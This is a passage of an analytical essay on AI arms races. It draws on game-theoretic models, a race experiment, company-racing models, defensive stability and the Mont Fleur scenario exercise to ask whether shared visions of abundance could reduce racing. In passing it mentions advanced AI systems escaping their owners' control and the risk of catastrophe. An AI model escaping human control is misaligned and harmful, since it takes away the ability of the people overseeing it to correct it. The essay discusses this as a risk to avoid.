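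War is destructive, so there is usually some way to divide what is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fail to agree on one. Part of his answer is that they hide their strength and resolve to get better terms. Another part is the commitment problem, which arises when a state that will be stronger later can't credibly promise not to use that strength.

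Suppose two countries would each have an even chance of winning a war today, but one is building an AI system that will raise its odds to 90 per cent. In a war, each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of everything at stake. Fighting now is therefore worth 40 per cent of the total to the declining country, a 50 per cent chance of winning minus the 10 per cent loss. A permanent 45 per cent share would be better, and the rising country would also prefer that deal to war because it would keep 55 per cent. But once the rising country is strong, it could offer almost nothing, and its rival would have to accept because a 10 per cent chance of winning minus the 10 per cent loss would make fighting worth zero.

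The rising country could try compensating its rival in advance, by handing over everything it produces before the shift in power. In Fearon's framework, this can prevent a war if the present makes up a large enough share of what is at stake, which with these numbers means at least 40 per cent. Abundance rules this out, because when nearly all the value comes after a thousandfold expansion, nothing a country owns today can compensate a rival for losing its share of that later value. The more abundant the future, the more an agreement depends on a promise about it, and goodwill alone is not enough to secure that promise.

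Nuclear powers would lose far more than a tenth of what is at stake by going to war with each other, so this reasoning points more often to a race or sabotage than to open war, though war is still possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the risks of racing, and think it most plausible when a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries. Katzke and Futerman worry that an adversary might launch limited attacks on data centres and chip factories, hoping they would not escalate. They cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

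Fear can also build up between countries that mean each other no harm. In this situation, called the security dilemma, one country's precautions look like preparations for attack, so the other takes precautions too. A vision of abundance can add to the problem. Katzke and Futerman point to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on how AI could improve the world. The essay also proposes that democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". An American reader may see this superiority as protecting the benefits of AI, but a Chinese official has reason to see a plan to make China defenceless, however much he would like those benefits.

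### How a larger prize can sharpen the contest

The economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas argued in a 2000 article, *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, that rivals who value the future more are less likely to be peaceful. People often assume the reverse, because such rivals have more to lose. Rivals who settle have to keep arming, since each settlement depends on the force behind it. Winning a fight gives one of them a lasting advantage, and that advantage is worth more to rivals who care more about the future.

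The following numbers are only an illustration. Two evenly matched rivals share 10 units today. If they settle, each gets 5 and spends 2.5 on arms to protect them. If they fight, they spend the same on arms and destroy 4 units, but the winner takes what is left, and everything in the next period too, with nobody left to arm against. Fighting costs each party 2 units on average today, its half of the destruction. It saves each party, again on average, the arms it would otherwise have to buy next time. So a party fights if

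present value of future spending on arms > 2.

Suppose a unit next period is worth half a unit today. If the next total is also 10, future spending on arms is worth 1.25 today and the rivals settle. If the next total is 100 and arms spending grows in proportion, that spending is worth 12.5 today and they fight, even though both could have lived well on half of the larger total.

Drexler's example gives the opposite answer because a fight in it destroys the growth, while in this illustration the winner inherits it. The illustration also counts every unit as equally valuable, so it ignores how much most people would dread an even chance of losing everything. But it does show that the result depends on how much the rivals must spend to stay safe while sharing. If inspections or cheap defences kept future arms spending at 2.5, the rivals would settle whether the next total was 10 or 100. A vision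 of abundance therefore has to reduce that spending if the prize is to grow without making a fight more attractive.

There is evidence from Colombia's civil war that the kind of income matters. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas used yearly records of violence in almost a thousand municipalities from 1988 to 2005. As world prices for coffee and oil moved, they compared how violence changed in places that produced more of each commodity with how it changed elsewhere. Because fighting in Colombia might itself affect the price of coffee, they used exports from other large producers, such as Brazil and Vietnam, to isolate price changes that came from abroad.

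A higher price went with less violence for coffee but more for oil. The price of coffee fell by about two thirds between 1997 and 2003, and violence rose more in the municipalities that grew more of it. The price of oil more than doubled between 1998 and 2005, and attacks by paramilitary groups rose more in the municipalities that produced oil. Dube and Vargas attribute the difference to who receives the money. Coffee takes a lot of labour, so a good price raises wages and makes joining an armed group less attractive. Oil takes little labour and pays royalties to local governments, and armed groups can seize that money.

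An economy in which AI does nearly all human work would be more like oil than coffee, because income would come from chips, power stations and models instead of wages. On this reasoning, abundance calms a contest if it reaches people widely and is hard to take from them, but inflames the contest if it is concentrated where one party can capture it. The comparison has limits, though. The armed groups in Colombia were recruiting poor farm workers in places where the state was weak, and the study compares municipalities, so it doesn't show how a richer country as a whole would behave. Great powers and AI companies don't hire from the pool of workers that abundance would enrich, so the calming effect of coffee may have no counterpart in their race.

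Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI directly. Two parties can each deploy AGI first. The leader pays a fixed cost and takes most of the value if the system is safe, and the follower gets the remaining share. Leading is better than following when

value of safe AGI > cost of deploying ÷ [chance that it is safe × (1 − 2 × follower's share)].

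With a cost of 1 and an 80 per cent chance of safety, the race starts once AGI is worth 1.25 if the follower gets nothing, 2.5 if the follower gets a quarter, and 12.5 if the follower gets 45 per cent. If AGI is worth 1,000, only a split within a tenth of a percentage point of equality prevents the race. Tan assumes that players value every unit equally, and this exaggerates the effect for parties who would be satisfied with less. But a vision of abundance would make players like Tan's more eager to deploy first if it persuaded them that the prize is enormous and promised the loser only a comfortable minimum.

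### How people behaved in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* studied human players rather than a mathematical model. It recruited 471 people online, of whom 338, in 172 pairs, entered the main analysis. In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The winner received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

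Unsafe choices were faster but raised the chance that a winner would lose all their earnings from the race. For a player who always chose unsafe, that chance reached 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 90 per cent group, two players who stayed safe for nine rounds would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose unsafe would average about 7 each. Players in that group still chose unsafe 56 per cent of the time.

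Both of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference, and people's general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis and is fragile. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (*p* = 0.048). When the researchers leave the player's first-round choice out of the analysis, the effect is slightly smaller and no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). In simpler analyses the effect reverses, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe, though that isn't significant at the 5 per cent level either.

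The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the simpler versions, the odds of a player choosing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after seeing the rival do so, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into 70 per cent. In the fuller versions, they were about 1.9 times as high. The result just misses significance (*p* = 0.057) in a model that allows for lasting differences between pairs. Since each player's choices depend on the whole history of the game, none of these figures isolates the effect of one move on the next.

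The pattern suggests defensive matching, but the game also rewarded exploiting a safe rival. In a nine-round race against a rival who was always safe, a single unsafe choice would win the whole prize at a risk of only 10 per cent, even in the most dangerous group. That would be worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying safe. A player who chose unsafe could have been trying to exploit a rival or guarding against being exploited. The setback also affected only a winner who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The experiment modestly supports the idea that people respond more to a rival's actions than to the danger itself. If so, a shared vision would slow a race mainly by leading to safer conduct that the other side could see.

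### Splitting up the pressure on AI companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the different pressures to race. In its model, three companies divide their computing between research that makes AI more capable, research that makes it safer, and serving customers. The longer they take to reach the final breakthrough, the more safety research they can do. In the baseline, racing companies get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they set a common pace to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent.

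The paper measures danger as accumulated hazard, on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers that total by about 0.083, which the paper expresses as 8.3 per cent. This threshold has three parts.

- Discounting contributes 0.25, because a reward is worth slightly less when it comes a month later.
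- Shared hazard contributes 0.50. Each company bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, so it gives that danger too little weight.
- The contest contributes 7.5, because an earlier arrival improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize from the others.

A shared vision could reduce the contest part only by narrowing the gap between winning and losing, as lower enmity does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Here each company keeps something whoever wins, and the winner also gets a prize. Multiplying both by the same factor again changes nothing, but if abundance mostly enlarges the prize, companies race harder.

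| Winner's prize compared with what each company keeps anyway | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8% | 49% |
| Three times as large (baseline) | 50% | 75% |
| Nine times as large | 95%, the most the model allows | 81% |

The 7.5 comes from the paper's assumption that racing companies put half their computing into capability research, not from a measurement. The paper makes the contest strong enough to produce that result, so the contest accounts for whatever the other two parts can't. The figure also depends heavily on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the whole hurdle falls to 1.7 and the contest's part to about 1. Removing the contest alone would then close 69 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common pace, compared with 91 per cent in the baseline. If the shared-hazard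 problem is solved first, those shares fall to 20 and 39 per cent respectively. The contest is an important pressure in all these versions, but the model isn't enough to show that it is the dominant one.

In the paper, a more attractive future adds no reason to hurry, because a larger reward raises the loss from waiting and the loss from a catastrophe by the same proportion. But the paper gives no value to the time before the reward arrives. If a party also values its life while waiting, it loses less from delay when the future is only slightly better than the present. A month's delay loses about 0.08 per cent of the future's value if that future is worth 1.5 times as much as a continuation of the present, and almost the full 0.25 per cent if it is worth a thousand times as much.

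Abundance can therefore triple the loss from delay, but the increase is tiny next to a contest part of 7.5. The increase matters more once the companies have agreed on a common pace, because discounting is then their only reason to hurry. Supporters of a slower pace should expect that people will later cite the vision that helped bring rivals together as a reason to go faster, especially people who are ill or old and may not live to see the cures.

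Convincing only one of the three companies to slow down would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only about a quarter as much as binding all three to the same restraint. If one slows to the common pace, the other two reduce their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. The paper makes a related point about the White House Accord of September 2026, which leaves each company free to choose its speed.

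### Making it harder to dominate

Drexler's answer to fear is defensive stability, meaning defences strong enough to make attack pointless. He builds on Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is mildest when defence has the advantage over attack and when each side can tell the other's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. Drexler thinks advanced AI could create both conditions by designing and mass-producing weapons that are useful only for defence, and by inspecting an adversary's forces closely enough to tell whether they are defensive.

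Inspections usually create a new danger, because an inspector who learns enough to verify an agreement may also learn where to strike. Drexler proposes structured transparency, arrangements that reveal only what the other side needs to know. For example, an AI system might examine a weapons factory and report only whether it complies.

His own payoffs let us calculate what defences are worth. Suppose a bid for dominance over a cooperating rival may fail, and failure leaves both sides with zero, the average value of mutual competition. Each side then needs the following confidence that the other will cooperate before it will do so itself.

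| Chance that a bid for dominance succeeds | Confidence needed that the other side will cooperate |
|---|---|
| 100% | Impossible to reach |
| 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 10% | 11% |

As defences improve, greed disappears almost at once, because a bid for domination with less than a 95 per cent chance of success is worth less than the 95 points from cooperating. Fear declines steadily. If a bid is certain to succeed, making everyone richer doesn't help as long as domination is worth even slightly more than sharing, because competing is then better whatever the rival does.

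All of this depends on whether such defences are possible. Drexler argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". His example is AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere to stop anyone making a pandemic organism. But the attacker would also have advanced AI, and "properly positioned" assumes that the defender has already put its systems in the right places. He admits that this level of intervention suggests dystopian possibilities. A system that can watch every gene synthesis machine gives a lot of power to whoever runs it.

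The order in which countries deploy defences also matters, because a country that can block retaliation can attack more safely. A shield that only one side has therefore makes the other less secure. If two rivals build their shields at different speeds, each will look as if it is preparing a first strike during the years when the slower one is exposed. Drexler's scenario avoids this by having governments verify each other's steps and shift their forces together. That requires a good deal of cooperation before the defences that are supposed to make cooperation safe are in place.

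Drexler's argument that uncertainty about winning discourages an arms race applies better to countries racing out of greed than to those racing out of fear. He acknowledges that when neither side can calculate the risks, building up forces to deter an attack looks the same in practice as seeking superiority. A country that is unsure of winning also can't rule out being beaten, and if that frightens it, it may go faster.

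Drexler would use coercive cooperation to put pressure on a reluctant rival, and he borrows Thomas Schelling's distinction between threats and warnings to do so. A threat is a promise to punish, which the other side may not believe because carrying it out would also hurt the side that made it. A warning describes what will happen anyway. A government can warn that an unrestrained arms race might destroy both countries without promising to punish anyone, which is more credible and less provocative than a threat.

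Drexler adds that if a rival understands that mutual security is feasible and still refuses it, the refusal may reveal hostile intentions, in which case stronger military preparations are a natural response. This reasoning is risky during a security dilemma. A government may refuse because it doubts the technology, distrusts the inspectors or fears what the proposal would reveal. If the other side treats that refusal as proof of hostility and builds up its military, it confirms the fears behind the refusal.

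### Treating the race as a problem of trust

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts two assumptions that supporters of racing make: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments care above all about survival. It argues that these assumptions make racing irrational. A project that threatens to disarm every rival invites attack before it is finished. A system strong enough to defeat any army would be catastrophic if its owners lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions, even in a democracy that raced to protect itself.

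These dangers explain why a lone racer gets only 2 in Katzke and Futerman's table, while mutual restraint is worth 10. With those payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than 50 per cent. Verification can therefore work even if it is far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman expect little from promises alone, because they think no realistic commitment can outweigh a threat to a state's survival. Verification does not change the payoffs, but it lets each side see that it has no reason to race.

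Katzke and Futerman also consider why arms control is rare even when arms races are expensive. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that it is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. The problem is worst for technologies that are spread throughout an economy and whose civilian and military versions look alike. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out arms control for AI in general. They think a project to build superintelligence is different, because it would need the largest data centres, which satellites and other national intelligence methods can already observe. They add that this would change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing.

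Tan argues that a shared danger does not restrain anyone once a race has begun. If the leader's system causes a disaster, the follower suffers just as much, so the potential harm does not affect the choice between leading and following. In an example where deployment costs 1, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the loser gets nothing, each party wants to be first if AGI is worth more than 1.25. If a disaster would do 10 units of harm, deploying is worthwhile in itself only if AGI is worth more than 3.75. Between those values, both parties rush to deploy something they expect to make them worse off. A larger disaster widens that range without changing the temptation to be first. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where holding back preserves the peace, so the prospect of a more destructive war deters both sides.

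Tan's result also shows how concern about safety can speed up a race. A party that believes it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to go first, and that reason grows stronger the worse the disaster it fears. An organisation could sincerely want abundance for everyone and still race because it thinks only it can deliver that safely.

Tan disagrees with Katzke and Futerman mostly because they make different assumptions about the rival. Tan assumes that somebody will deploy, so a party that waits gives up the lead and gains no safety. Katzke and Futerman assume that if a government holds back, its rival may hold back as well. In a trust dilemma, racing and mutual restraint are both stable outcomes, so Tan describes a race that has already started, while Katzke and Futerman describe a way to avoid one. To avoid it, verification has to be working before each side concludes that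 the other has committed to racing.

Their solution is also hard to combine with a vision of abundance. It stops everyone from building superintelligence, which only works if such a project can be distinguished from ordinary uses of AI. Drexler's thousandfold expansion needs extremely capable AI throughout the economy. As countries approach that expansion, AI becomes more widespread, and its civilian and military versions become harder to tell apart. Arms control usually fails under these conditions. Rivals could agree to delay the most powerful systems and accept a smaller abundance in the meantime. To get the full abundance, they will need something closer to Drexler's defences, or joint control of the systems that produce it.

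### Questions for judging a particular rivalry

Greed and fear need different remedies, so it helps to find out which is stronger before drafting one. Stated motives are a poor guide, because a party that wants more than its share will usually say it is only protecting itself.

- If the rival stopped, and inspectors could prove it, would this party stop too? A frightened party has good reason to accept. One that keeps finding new objections to a halt it could verify probably wants the lead for itself.
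- Would losing leave it worse off than today, or only less rich than the winner? If the loser would still be safe and prosperous, a credible larger share may be enough. If it could lose its independence, or a company could cease to exist, a larger share won't settle the matter.
- How quickly could a lead become force or permanent control, and could others catch up first? Fear deserves more weight when the conversion is fast and hard to reverse.
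- What makes it speed up? Acceleration after good news about profits or economic growth suggests greed. Acceleration after a rival's breakthrough suggests fear, although a party that wants to win may also respond to a close competitor.
- What does it ask for in negotiations? Demands about revenue, territory or market share concern the division of gains. Demands for inspections, limits on the rival's systems or a veto over their use concern security.
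- Would it accept a smaller total in return for protection from domination? A party driven mainly by fear should be willing to give up some abundance for that, and a vision that offers it only more abundance has misread what it needs.

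## Drafting a future that rivals could each accept

A shared vision has to satisfy both a party that wants more and a party that fears domination. Its drafters have to decide whether to describe the future itself or only the conditions for reaching a good one, who takes part, and what content would lead anyone to act. At every step, they can make the text easier to sign by leaving out a point of disagreement.

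### A destination or a set of conditions

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, sorts proposals for a good world after AGI into five overlapping groups.

- **Abundance.** Great wealth and better tools for bargaining make cooperation pay better than conflict. Drexler's paretotopia belongs here.
- **Liberal pluralism.** Communities pursue their own ideas of a good life, and anyone who dislikes the result can leave.
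- **Waypoints.** Humanity puts off permanent choices until it understands more.
- **Cosmic bargains.** Humanity accepts a limited part of the universe from AI systems that could have taken all of it.
- **Extrapolated preferences.** AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for longer, and then helps to bring that about.

Some of these specify a destination, as a cosmic bargain does by fixing who gets what. Others specify what the survey calls a "generator", a process or set of conditions, such as liberal pluralism, that should produce good outcomes whatever those turn out to be. The survey also counts abundance as a generator because it relies on incentives, although a promise of thousandfold expansion specifies a destination too.

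The philosopher Will MacAskill argues for creating the conditions for "viatopia", an intermediate stage from which humanity is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can see that a good education will keep options open. He distrusts utopias because each generation's idea of a perfect society tends to appal later generations. But he also thinks that solving one urgent problem at a time won't be enough when AI brings many at once. His provisional list of conditions includes material abundance, technological capability, a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, keeping many futures open, and organising public debate so that better arguments win over time.

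Rivals can agree on conditions more easily than on destinations, since two governments that disagree about religion and party rule can both want a low risk of catastrophe. But some of MacAskill's conditions would divide rivals badly. A one-party state could read the clause about public debate as a demand for a free press. The front-runner gives up the most by keeping many futures open, because it loses in one of them. Technological capability is good for humanity in general, but the rivals are racing to get it first.

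Liberal pluralism has a related difficulty, according to the survey. A right to leave needs an enforcer strong enough to uphold it against any government or AI system, and nobody can leave that enforcer's reach. A rule against permanent decisions also has to be nearly permanent itself. The survey suggests constitutions as a partial model because they are hard but not impossible to amend. Rivals who agree on conditions would still have to decide who enforces them, so they would still be arguing about power.

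Conditions probably also motivate people less than destinations do. A minister can set a date and a budget for curing a disease, and voters can picture the result. Few people would accept higher taxes or a slower economy to keep future options open. But destinations force the parties to say what they want, and some of what they want is incompatible.

One destination in the survey, "stratified utopia", is meant to avoid this by giving different values different places. People who care about family, festivals and sacred sites mostly want Earth and the near future, while people who want to create as much value as possible mostly want distant galaxies. If that is right, each group could get about 99 per cent of what it wants from the same universe. But this division does little for two states that both want to control the same sea lanes in the same decade.

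The survey's most important finding for a drafter is that the visions tend not to explain the transition. They describe a stable end state and skip the period when AI is advancing, the tools for coordination are incomplete and it is still unsettled who will hold power. One question in the survey is what would prevent a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives. A convincing vision could make that scramble worse. If everyone believes that the expansion is coming and that shares will be hard to change afterwards, the months before it are the best time to seize a larger share. A draft therefore has to address who controls AI in the interim, even if it only records that the parties haven't agreed.

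According to the survey, people also often argue about which future to aim for when their real disagreement is about something else, such as whether attack will be easier than defence. Someone who expects attack to be easy may reluctantly prefer concentrated power, while someone who expects strong defences will want it spread out. Two delegations with this disagreement could negotiate the wording of a vision for a year without resolving it. They would do better to commission a joint study of defences.

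### Opponents drafting together in South Africa

The survey states that it draws almost entirely on writing from AI safety, effective altruism, the rationalist community and analytic philosophy. A government outside those circles would have reason to treat a vision from them as somebody else's plan. The obvious remedy is for opponents to draft together, as a group of South Africans did in 1991 and 1992.

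The South African government released Nelson Mandela in February 1990 and legalised his party, the African National Congress (ANC). Between then and the first election open to all races, in April 1994, dozens of forums brought opponents together to discuss housing, education, the economy and the constitution. Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, was asked in mid-1991 to organise one more conference on the economy. According to Dale Williams, writing on the South African opinion site Thought Leader, le Roux was sceptical of conferences where delegates repeated their stated positions. He decided instead to have a group write scenarios, or stories about what might happen.

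Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (2019) reprints the group's 1992 report with an introduction by its facilitator, Adam Kahane, who then worked at Shell.

1. Le Roux and the political scientist Vincent Maphai consulted members of the ANC and the smaller Pan Africanist Congress, and put together a team of 22 politicians, trade unionists, academics and business people. All of them took part in a personal capacity, so nobody had to defend a party line.
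2. The team first met in September 1991 at the Mont Fleur conference centre near Cape Town. Before considering the future, its members had to agree on what was wrong in the present, including a government without legitimacy, a stagnant economy and communities that were falling apart.
3. They came up with 30 stories about the next ten years. A member could challenge a story for being implausible or inconsistent, but not for being unwelcome. One in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate South Africa failed this test. Nine stories survived, and by the end of a second workshop in November there were four.
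4. After research and outside consultation, the team settled the four scenarios at a third workshop in March 1992.
5. It published them as a 14-page newspaper insert, made a 30-minute video and presented them to more than 50 groups, including the leaderships of rival parties. It disbanded at the end of the year.

In *Ostrich*, the white minority government avoids a negotiated settlement. In *Lame Duck*, a settlement is reached but constrains the new government. In *Icarus*, a popular government spends more than the economy can sustain. In *Flight of the Flamingos*, the country grows slowly and everyone shares in the gains.

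Three of these four are failures. Kahane says the participants agreed that certain popular solutions could not work, including armed revolution, continued minority rule and socialism, but never agreed on a concrete solution. Ruling out the unworkable ones left the outline of a good outcome. This fits the survey's observation that people agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. Two AI rivals might likewise start with the outcomes both would regard as failures.

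Mont Fleur provides only indirect evidence about shared visions, because the team never wrote a vision in Kahane's sense. He says organisers must keep scenarios, which describe what might happen, separate from visions, which describe what people want. He thinks people could discuss taboo subjects because they were only telling stories and weren't committing themselves to anything. People drafting a text for rival governments to endorse would lose some of that freedom, which is one reason to begin in track two.

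### Did Mont Fleur change anything?

Several people who later held power said it did. Trevor Manuel, a team member who became finance minister, told Kahane that he had internalised the scenarios and could still recite them. He also said it was "not a straight line" from Mont Fleur to the government's later economic programme. Tito Mboweni, another member, became governor of the central bank in 1999 and promised in his inaugural address that "we are not Icarus". F. W. de Klerk, the last president under apartheid, heard about the team's work and reportedly said "I am not an Ostrich". Kahane adds that at least one party reconsidered its approach to the constitutional talks.

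This evidence shows that people kept using the scenarios' vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that the scenarios changed policy, because most of it comes from people who took part in the exercise or ran it. The same people also had other influences. Graham Galer's *Scenarios of change in South Africa* describes earlier scenarios by Clem Sunter of the mining company Anglo American, who presented his "High Road" and "Low Road" to ANC leaders before the settlement. Two more exercises, one backed by the companies Nedcor and Old Mutual and the other by the financial group Sanlam, covered the transition at about the same time as Mont Fleur.

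Williams recounts a story from the researcher Nick Segal that suggests a different route to influence. After the team presented its scenarios to some ministers, Derek Keys, the minister of economic affairs, mentioned that he had slides about the economy in his car. They showed that South Africa was much poorer than the team had believed. Manuel discussed the slides with Mandela, who told a newspaper a week later that if the political deadlock continued, a democratic government might inherit an economy it could not repair. Manuel said the conversation with Keys was profound for him because the team was trying to understand the dangers in *Icarus*.

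If this account is right, the scenario work helped by getting opponents to meet and giving them a reason to take bad news seriously. The attractive flamingo scenario seems to have mattered less. For AI, the equivalent might be two delegations that meet to discuss abundance and end up exchanging evidence about how often their most advanced systems escape control.

The choice of members also mattered, because some who didn't yet hold office soon would, and they took the team's ideas into government. The organisers couldn't have known exactly who would rise, but they chose people with influence in their own communities. Kahane regrets that the team left out the Inkatha Freedom Party, a largely Zulu party whose supporters were fighting the ANC's in those years. Inkatha joined the 1994 election only about a week before voting began. A vision that Washington and Beijing wrote without the leading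 AI companies or the states that make advanced chips could have the same weakness.

### What happened to Dutch visions after ten years

Dutch researchers have followed similar exercises for longer. In participatory backcasting, people with a stake in a problem describe a desirable future, then work backwards to the steps that would lead there. Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, used documents and about 30 interviews to trace three such projects from the 1990s. One imagined attractive foods replacing much of the meat people eat. Another imagined farmland that also served nature, recreation and water management. The third reimagined how households buy and cook food.

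All three projects produced visions and plans for action, and individual participants in each changed how they saw the problem. Five to ten years later, the projects on meat substitutes and land use had led to a good deal of further work in research, business, government and public groups, but the household project had led to very little. Even in the two better cases, the results were what Quist calls niches, small areas of new activity within an otherwise unchanged system. Quist and two colleagues returned to the subject in *The impact and spinn-off of participatory backcasting: from vision to niche* (2011).

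He attributes the difference partly to champions who kept promoting a vision, senior people in the participating organisations who protected it, and participants who contributed money as well as attending. Having one vision instead of several also helped. The visions that lasted changed as new people joined, but kept enough of their original content to remain a guide.

Three cases can't show which of these factors mattered most, since the successful projects differed from the unsuccessful one in many ways. Quist was also close to the work, having conducted a project on household nutrition himself, though this makes it easier to believe his finding that the household case achieved little. Nobody in the food projects feared that a competitor's success would leave them defenceless, an advantage that an AI agreement would lack. If willing participants with government funding reached only niches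 after a decade, rivals who expect AGI within a few years shouldn't count on a vision to spread by itself.

Quist also found that individuals changed their minds fairly easily, but that groups had a much harder time doing so together. This is a problem for Drexler's strategy, which requires many institutions to share a picture of the future and to know that the others share it. A workshop can give 20 people new ideas without changing the ministries they work for.

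### How a consensus can hide politics

In *CAUTION! Transitions Ahead* (2007), Elizabeth Shove and Gordon Walker criticised transition management, a related Dutch approach in which stakeholders agree on a long-term vision of a sustainable society and governments steer towards it through experiments. They asked who decides what the problem is, who gets to speak for "us", and who loses if the vision comes true. When organisers treat these as questions of good management, they make political choices without having to defend them as political. Participants may then think they have discovered a common interest that actually results from how they were selected.

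Kahane says that the core of a scenario discussion has no place for positions or values, only for facts and logic. Yet the *Icarus* team reached conclusions on some of South Africa's most contested political questions, including that socialism could not work and that rapid public spending would end in a crash. Kahane reports that business people found this message reassuring. The left-wing political economist Patrick Bond titled a 1993 essay on such exercises "Scenario Plundering". Even Williams, who supports the cautious policies that followed, admits that the country had yet to show that they helped the poor as well as the rich.

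The team may still have been right about the economy. Several of the left's leading economists took part, and they may have changed their minds for good reasons. But a plausibility test gives a lot of power to whoever has the most authority on what is plausible. In talks about AI, that would often be the companies building it. If their experts say that a pause is unrealistic, or that only very large private laboratories can produce abundance, those claims could enter the vision as facts.

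Drafters can reduce this risk by recording which options they rejected and why, so that outsiders can dispute the reasons. They can also ask a critic to rewrite the vision from the point of view of whoever would lose most under it. These steps make the politics of drafting easier to see but don't remove it.

### Imagining a better society

Once the right people have agreed on a text, the next question is whether reading or writing about an ideal future makes people more likely to work for it. There is some experimental evidence on this. In *Functions of Utopia* (2018), Fernando and colleagues ran an experiment with 201 US residents recruited online. Three groups wrote about their own ideal society, and two of these also answered questions about it or about the present one. A control group did neither. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to take action, donate, volunteer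 or talk to others to change society.

The people who had imagined a utopia averaged 4.76 and the control group averaged 4.34, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person from the utopia group would be more willing than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 60 per cent of the time. Imagining a utopia had a somewhat larger effect on people's view of the present. It made them less satisfied with their society and less inclined to think it fair, each by nearly half a standard deviation.

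In a further experiment with 197 people, those who described an ideal society and then their current one became more willing to act. Those who described them in the reverse order were no more willing than people who hadn't imagined an ideal at all. Describing only the ideal worked just as well as the first order, perhaps because people compared it with the present without prompting. A drafter could take this as a weak reason to open with the future and then turn to present dangers.

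These results support the idea that a vision can motivate people, but they transfer badly to a negotiated text. Each participant wrote a private utopia, so nobody had to give up a favourite part of it to satisfy an opponent. The experiments measured what participants said they wanted to do, a few minutes after writing, and wanting to volunteer takes no effort. The drop in satisfaction with the present is also awkward for governments, because a ruling party that depends on people thinking the current system is fair may not welcome a vision that makes them doubt it.

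The kind of utopia also seems to matter. *Greens or Space Invaders* (Fernando and colleagues, 2020) compared an ecological utopia with a science-fiction one full of advanced technology, and the ecological one did more to motivate social change. Drexler's orbital spacecraft and solar-system industry are much closer to the science-fiction one. A drafter might motivate more people by describing clean rivers and free time in the main text and moving asteroid mining to an appendix.

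### When a pleasant future reduces effort

Research on personal goals is less encouraging. *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) reports four experiments in which people asked to imagine an ideal future had less energy, on physical and behavioural measures, than people who questioned that future, imagined it going badly or imagined something neutral. The loss was larger when the fantasy concerned a more pressing need.

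Earlier studies by Oettingen and others found similar results outside the laboratory. Overweight women who had more positive fantasies about losing weight lost less over a year. Hip-replacement patients who had more positive fantasies about recovery had recovered less well two weeks after surgery, according to their physiotherapists. Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2019), in *From Feeling Good to Doing Good*, explain that such fantasies help people feel accomplished and happy but lead to low effort and little success. Much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers, so independent replication would strengthen it.

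The two lines of research seem to conflict, because Fernando and colleagues found that imagining an ideal society raised people's willingness to act. They suggest that thinking about an ideal society naturally brings the real one to mind, which a daydream about one's own future may not do. The results could also differ because Fernando and colleagues asked about intentions, while Kappes and Oettingen looked for signs of energy. Someone could therefore leave a conference on the benefits of AI more willing to help but less able to get started.

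Which effect is stronger may depend on how much people are asked to do. In a 2013 article with Eesha Sharma, Kappes and Oettingen reported that imagining an ideal solution to a crisis made people less willing to give to charity when the request was large, but not when it was small. If that result carries over to officials, which nobody has shown, a glowing vision would get plenty of signatures on a declaration, which is a small request, but make officials less willing to agree later to very large ones, such as admitting foreign inspectors to a data centre or giving up a six-month lead.

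Kappes and Oettingen think people do better when the future they imagine includes obstacles and setbacks. The Mont Fleur team did this by publishing three scenarios of failure alongside one of success. A vision of abundance could similarly describe how the parties might fail to reach it, and spend more pages on the period before abundance than on abundance itself.

### Sacred values and material rewards

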